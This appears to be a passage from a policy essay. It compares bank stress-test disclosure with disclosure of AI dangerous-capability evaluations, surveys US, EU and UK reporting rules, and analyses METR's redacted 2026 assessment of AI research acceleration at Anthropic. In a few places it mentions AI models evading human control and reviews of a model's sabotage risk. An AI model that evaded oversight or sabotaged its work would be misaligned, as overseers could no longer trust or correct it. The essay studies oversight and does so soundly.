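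*Rollover risk and stress test credibility* also lets supervisors bias their reports, but they incur a penalty for doing so. The larger the penalty, the more credible the supervisor. A fairly credible supervisor can sometimes prevent bank failures by making the overall results look better than they are. Investors would ignore the same report from a supervisor with little credibility, who therefore has to publish results for individual banks and accept runs on some of them. Society would choose an intermediate level of credibility, because perfect credibility would rule out the small distortions that can stop a panic.

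This argument for bias doesn't apply to dangerous-capability evaluations. A solvent bank can fail because its lenders expect it to, so a reassuring report can prevent the failure. A reassuring report doesn't change whether an AI model can help build a weapon, and it may lead a regulator to release a model that can.

### What happened when supervisors published their results

Investors appear to learn from stress tests. Goldstein and Leitner cite several studies showing that the results contain new information and move market prices. But Heitz and Wheeler list six studies of US and European announcements and call the findings mixed on how informative the tests were. Their own study covers US banks with $10 billion to $50 billion in assets, which ran the tests themselves and reported the results on different days. The staggered dates make it easier to separate the effect of a bank's result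 from news that moved all bank shares on the same day.

Even a large price movement wouldn't prove that publication was a good idea. In Example F, publishing every result in good times would raise the price of strong banks' assets from 103.5 to 120 and lower the price of weak banks' assets to 60, but it would also cause 20 failures. A researcher who looked only at prices would correctly conclude that the test was highly informative but would miss the failures.

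The calmer markets that followed the 2009 US test are weak evidence that disclosure alone works, because the government had also promised capital to any bank that couldn't raise it privately. Goldstein and Leitner think the main purpose of publishing the results was probably to make that promise credible.

European supervisors had less success. In July 2010 they passed both of the Irish banks they tested, but by the end of November Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. In July 2011 they passed Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank that governments had to rescue that October. Publishing more detail can help investors spot a lenient test, but it can't make a "pass" reliable if the crisis the test simulates is milder than the real one. Similarly, publishing every score from an AI evaluation with poor elicitation doesn't make those scores reliable.

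### The Federal Reserve's rules in 2026

The latest US dispute is about how much the public should know about the test itself. Hintze (2026) traces the reforms to a 2024 lawsuit in which the plaintiffs complained that the Federal Reserve's opaque models produced volatile and sometimes unjust results. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) proposed to publish its models and scenarios every year and to invite comments on the scenarios and on any important model change before it takes effect. In February, the Federal Reserve (2026) kept banks' existing capital requirements in place until 2027 so that the new requirements could reflect public comments.

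The Federal Reserve's board approved the final stress test rules on 30 September by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The rules closely follow the proposals, according to a Chinese news report by 鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. The report adds that, from 2028, the Federal Reserve will also base each bank's capital requirement on the average of its last two results. The Federal Reserve expects the reforms to roughly halve the yearly swings in requirements without changing their overall level much.

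Michael Barr cast the only vote against the changes and warned that they would significantly weaken the test and make banks less resilient. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, thinks supervisors should stop using the test to set capital requirements and use it to look for weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. All the large banks had passed the test again earlier in the year, then paid shareholders a record amount.

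Publishing the stress-test models makes it easier for banks to find mistakes in them but, as Leitner and Williams warned, also makes it easier for banks to game them. An AI regulator could compromise by consulting the public on the kinds of harm it tests for and the pass marks, while keeping the test questions private. It would have to be careful whose comments it followed, because the few developers who know far more than anyone else about testing frontier models also have an interest in passing.

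### How far the comparison with AI holds

In a bank stress test, the supervisor is the sender and investors are the receivers, so the authority with the power to act already has the full results. Goldstein and Leitner's model gives a reason to tell investors less, but not to tell the supervisor less, so an AI developer couldn't cite stress tests to justify giving a regulator a coarse report. The closest AI equivalent would be a regulator that receives the full evaluation results and publishes only part of them.

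Even the case for a shorter public report applies only partly to dangerous-capability evaluations. A weak bank becomes safer when investors can't identify it, because it can sell its asset for a better price, but a dangerous model doesn't become safer when it gets the same label as a harmless one. The hospital network from the earlier example is more like the weak bank, since a weak defender is safer while attackers can't identify it.

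Pooling also requires a precise estimate of what each group is worth. In Example F, if investors thought middling banks were worth 83 instead of 85, the "sound" group would average just under 100 in bad times, so all its members would have to keep their assets and failures would rise from 15 to 50. Even bank supervisors, who measure losses in money and have records of past recessions, misjudged Dexia. AI evaluators have no common unit for the harm a model could cause and no series of past disasters to check their estimates against. Anthropic's judgement that a model fell short of CB-2 could easily be off by more than the investors' estimate in Example F.

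A bank supervisor can more easily stick to its disclosure rule when it tests many banks. The shares of strong and weak banks will then be close to what it expected, so the rule that looked best before the tests will still look best afterwards. Goldstein and Leitner contrast this with a single strong bank, which would rather reveal its strength than get the same label as weaker banks. An AI developer that releases one or two models at a time is in the same position as the single bank.

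Annual testing also lets bank regulators average two years of results, which makes sense if much of the change from one year to the next comes from the scenario or the stress-test models. AI evaluators can't simply copy this, because a jump between two generations of an AI model may be what the regulator needs to see. If the share of dangerous tasks a developer's models could complete rose from 20% to 80%, the two-model average would be 50%. Averaging is better suited to repeated tests of the same model, provided that the evaluator also reports the highest score.

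Supervisors also have legal powers that private evaluators lack. The Federal Reserve can demand data from banks and use the results to set their capital requirements. Goldstein and Leitner cite earlier work by Prescott and by Leitner showing that publishing supervisory information can make it harder to collect from banks. This problem is worse for a private evaluator such as SecureBio, which needs the developer's permission to test. Private evaluators may therefore have to offer some confidentiality in exchange for access. A regulator with a legal right to the models and test records would have less need to do so, though it would still depend on developers to explain results that the records don't make clear.

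## What current rules and one redacted 2026 assessment hold back

Few authorities that oversee frontier AI can demand test records the way a bank supervisor can, though the European Union comes closest. California and New York make developers publish their results but let them write the summaries, while the British and US governments have relied mainly on voluntary access. In the autumn of 2026, an outside evaluator examined Anthropic's internal evidence unusually closely but could publish only part of what it saw.

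### What developers have to tell regulators and the public

Developers that sign the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send the European Commission's AI Office a risk report on each of their most capable models by the time they put the model on the market. They may redact that report only where national security law requires it. They have to give the public only a summary, and only where assessing or reducing the risks requires one. The summary may leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act applies whether or not a developer signs. Since August 2026, the Act has allowed the Commission to request further documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer that doesn't cooperate, so the Commission can ask for the results behind a summary.

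California relies more on publication. SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers to post a report before they make a new frontier model available (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53*, 2025). The largest developers' reports must summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. According to ZwillGen, a US law firm, a system card can meet this duty, and developers may redact what they need to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The statute requires them to describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for removing it allows, and to keep the unredacted version for five years.

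The state doesn't automatically receive much more. The largest developers must assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *California's SB 53*, and they send summaries of those assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. SB 53 doesn't require developers to send the raw results, and it gives the office no new power to demand them.

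Officials learn more than the public about safety incidents. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The public can't obtain these reports under the state's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), but the attorney general or the emergency office may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies.

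*California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. The definition doesn't include faster AI research, so a developer could argue that it need not report a measurement of how much its models speed up its own research, even though faster research could make all of those dangers arrive sooner.

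New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules under it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required public reports and the definition of catastrophic risk as identical to California's. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, at 72 hours. The largest developers must also file a "disclosure statement", but Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* lists its contents as the company's identity, contact details and owners, so the department will learn nothing about test results from it.

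Federal arrangements are harder to describe because the government has disclosed little about them. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. The power to pull a model from the market gives the government strong leverage over developers, even if sharing is voluntary. But a developer that doesn't know which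 results would lead to a withdrawal has a reason to volunteer as few as possible.

Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. In a written answer on 3 December (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026), a Foreign Office minister described the institute's relationships with developers, including Anthropic, as strong and said it "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". Both accounts can be true if the institute tests most leading models but can't insist on testing every one.

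The institute has published results both with and without naming the models. In May 2024 it gave the scores of five models under colour names such as Red and Purple, so readers could see how capable the leading models had become but couldn't tell which company needed better safeguards. That November, it and its US counterpart published test results for a named model, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute's findings can also appear in a developer's own system card, as they did for GPT-6 Astra.

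### Two versions of "not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Under the version in force since July 2026, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and automated research is plausibly the cause (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra works at METR, the non-profit evaluator that later examined the question, but she took no part in that assessment and didn't see the unredacted version.

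Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August, covering February to July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" but was less confident in it, because its models had become too capable for its best task-based tests. Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for misuse. It had not noticed the gap earlier, so no disclosure rule could have made it report the gap sooner.

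Anthropic told the public that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its products and that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Benzinga reported in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differed. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

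The public wording was compatible with Anthropic's private best guess of 1.97, which is below the threshold of 2, but the public couldn't see how close the estimate was to that threshold. The two versions aren't enough to tell why Anthropic worded them differently. A company may leave out such a remark to protect the figures behind it or to shorten a long argument.

The omission can change a reader's decision. Suppose a company's estimate of its speed-up follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the central estimate is 1.5, there is a 5% chance that the true figure exceeds 2. If it is 1.95, the chance is 43%. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is a fair summary of either case. A regulator that requires new safeguards whenever the chance is above 25% would require them in the second case. But if it had only the summary, and thought the two cases equally likely, it would put the chance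 at 24% and would not require them.

Readers could have protected themselves by assuming the worst figure the phrase allowed, just as Grossman's buyers assume a box holds exactly six apples when the seller claims it holds at least six. The highest speed-up consistent with "not yet by a factor of 2" is just under 2, close to METR's 1.97. Grossman's buyers can reason this way because they know the seller always wants them to think the box holds more apples. A company that was vague about every figure to protect trade secrets would use the same phrase for a speed-up of 1.5, and a reader who assumed the worst would be wrong.

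In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the risk is high.

In a filing for its stock market listing that week, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra thought it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Since the policy counts expected progress, the company can change its verdict without running a new test, and outsiders can't derive the verdict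 from published scores.

Twelve weeks passed between Anthropic's August report and METR's review. If models were improving twice as fast as before, they gained as much in those 12 weeks as they would previously have gained in 24. Brinsa argues that such a delay matters more when a model is already helping to build its successor, because the delay uses up time in which oversight could still have an effect.

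### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about 15 interviews. It took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. The evaluators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal figures on training, staffing and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves and were not given the chance. Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

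In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of METR's evidence came from a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's August report made a different comparison, with how fast its research would go without AI.

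| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The interval in the second row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't cover the choice of which models to include or how to treat task difficulty, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An evaluator that could choose its analysis after seeing all the answers could therefore have defended a figure well below 2 or well above it. By publishing the whole range, METR let readers see how much the figure depended on that choice. The one-sentence summary above AP's (2026) story gave the finding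 as "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", and left out both the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

The unreleased models made a large difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could have argued that Anthropic had made one big jump and then carried on at its old pace. Adding the unreleased models rules this out, in his view, and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Most legal duties to publish begin when a developer releases a model, so a developer could comply fully and still leave out the models that show the trend most clearly.

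METR could share its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. METR reported this reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the same competitive grounds.

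The missing evidence concerns the future pace of AI development as well as the current one. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so legislators can't check one of the findings they would most want to verify when deciding whether to act now or wait.

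Outsiders can still challenge what METR did publish. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half. His formula makes progress proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 multiplied by computing power for experiments to the power of 0.45. If AI doubled effective labour and nothing else changed, progress would be only 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubled its computing power for experiments, which Tadepalli thinks it would have good reason to do, progress would be twice as fast.

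METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument concerns the computing power that researchers use to try out ideas. His explanation matters for policy because it supports rules that restrict such computing power. He could make the argument because METR had published its 80% estimate, but settling it would require Anthropic's figures.

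### What a notice of redaction tells the reader

METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore knew that the withheld evidence existed, but not what it showed. This removes the protection a silent manager has in Dye's model, where outsiders can't tell whether the manager has any information to disclose.

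A notice of this kind is most useful when readers also know how the developer chose what to remove. Suppose half the evidence behind an assessment is alarming and half is reassuring. If the developer redacts nine items in ten for commercial reasons, regardless of what they show, half the visible items are still alarming, so the redactions cause no bias. If it redacts nine in ten of the alarming items but only five in ten of the reassuring ones, 17% of the visible items are alarming. A reader who took them as a fair sample would be badly misled. A notice that most of the evidence was missing would alert the reader to this risk but would not correct the bias.

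METR's conclusions offer better protection than the notice alone, because METR reached them after seeing both the visible and the hidden items. Anthropic could remove evidence but could not change those conclusions. The reader still has to trust METR's competence and independence, even though an evaluator needs the developer's goodwill to be invited back. METR also warned that it couldn't clearly describe some of the redactions without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to protect.

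For comparison, in March METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, and listed the non-public evidence it had received, including passages that Anthropic had left out of the public version. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) added details about redactions. METR's 2026 Frontier Risk Report covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

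| METR's work | What it told readers about the missing material |
|---|---|
| Sabotage review, March | It saw the unredacted report and discussed the cuts made for the public |
| Research automation review, May | Anthropic asked it to comment on no particular redactions, but the case relied substantially on non-public evidence |
| Frontier Risk Report on four companies | Except where it said otherwise, nothing redacted was important to its conclusions |
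| Assessment of acceleration, November | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative |

The third row makes the fourth more informative. If METR attached the same warning to everything it published, readers would learn nothing from it. Because METR had been willing to write that nothing important was missing, readers could tell from its November notice that this case was different.

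The second row shows that a redaction notice can miss withheld evidence, because a developer has nothing to redact if it never puts the evidence in its report. METR noted that Anthropic's February case drew on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public couldn't see in full, but METR didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave them out.

The May review also shows that a reviewer who can see the evidence can check the argument as well as the conclusion. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not with the case for it. It criticised the size, wording and framing of the staff survey, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had to rely on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public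 report that the model had automated a key field of research. A reader who had seen only "very low risk" would have had the right answer without knowing how weak Anthropic's case for it was. Readers of the November assessment can't examine METR's reasoning this closely, because so much of it rests on evidence they haven't seen.

California's redaction rule gives weaker protection than METR's terms. Under SB 53, the developer must itself describe the character of what it removed and justify the removal, but it doesn't have to say how far its conclusions depend on the removed material. A legislature could borrow METR's version by requiring an outsider who has read the original to state whether the public text supports the same conclusions. This wouldn't reveal any trade secrets, and it would expose a public summary that was much more reassuring than the original.

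Redaction has another drawback, which models with a single regulator leave out. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written before METR published its assessment, argues that the study of how AI systems might escape human control is too young for outsiders just to audit companies against a standard, because there are no settled methods and developers don't make standardised claims that anyone could verify. Researchers have to develop the standards by arguing over the evidence, which they can't do if they see only the verdicts. An evaluator's opinion may be good enough for this year's decision without making anyone else better at judging next year's models.

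### A committee asks for the full report

On 27 November the House of Commons committee that covers business and science asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's British and Irish operations, refused on 4 December. In her letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), she wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

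Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still share it with the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December.

Byrne's distinction is right, because confidential access could help competitors only if the committee leaked the document. Anthropic could make a leak less likely by letting a few members read it in a secure room without taking copies. White's letter doesn't discuss confidential access, perhaps because the committee first asked for a full copy with no confidentiality condition.

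METR has seen far more than the committee, although it has no power over Anthropic. The committee has little direct power either, but it can question ministers and recommend legislation. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary, but also credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation. If developers expect every confidential assessment to reach legislators, some may admit fewer evaluators, much as a duty to disclose can discourage testing. A legal duty to admit evaluators would prevent developers from responding this way.

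How much the full report would help the committee depends on what the committee has to decide. More evidence about the current pace would not help if the committee would recommend the same law whether Anthropic's models were improving at 1.3 times or three times the old rate. The analysis of bottlenecks is more likely to matter, because the committee could wait for better evidence if it expected the acceleration to stop within months, but would have to recommend limits soon if it expected the acceleration to continue.
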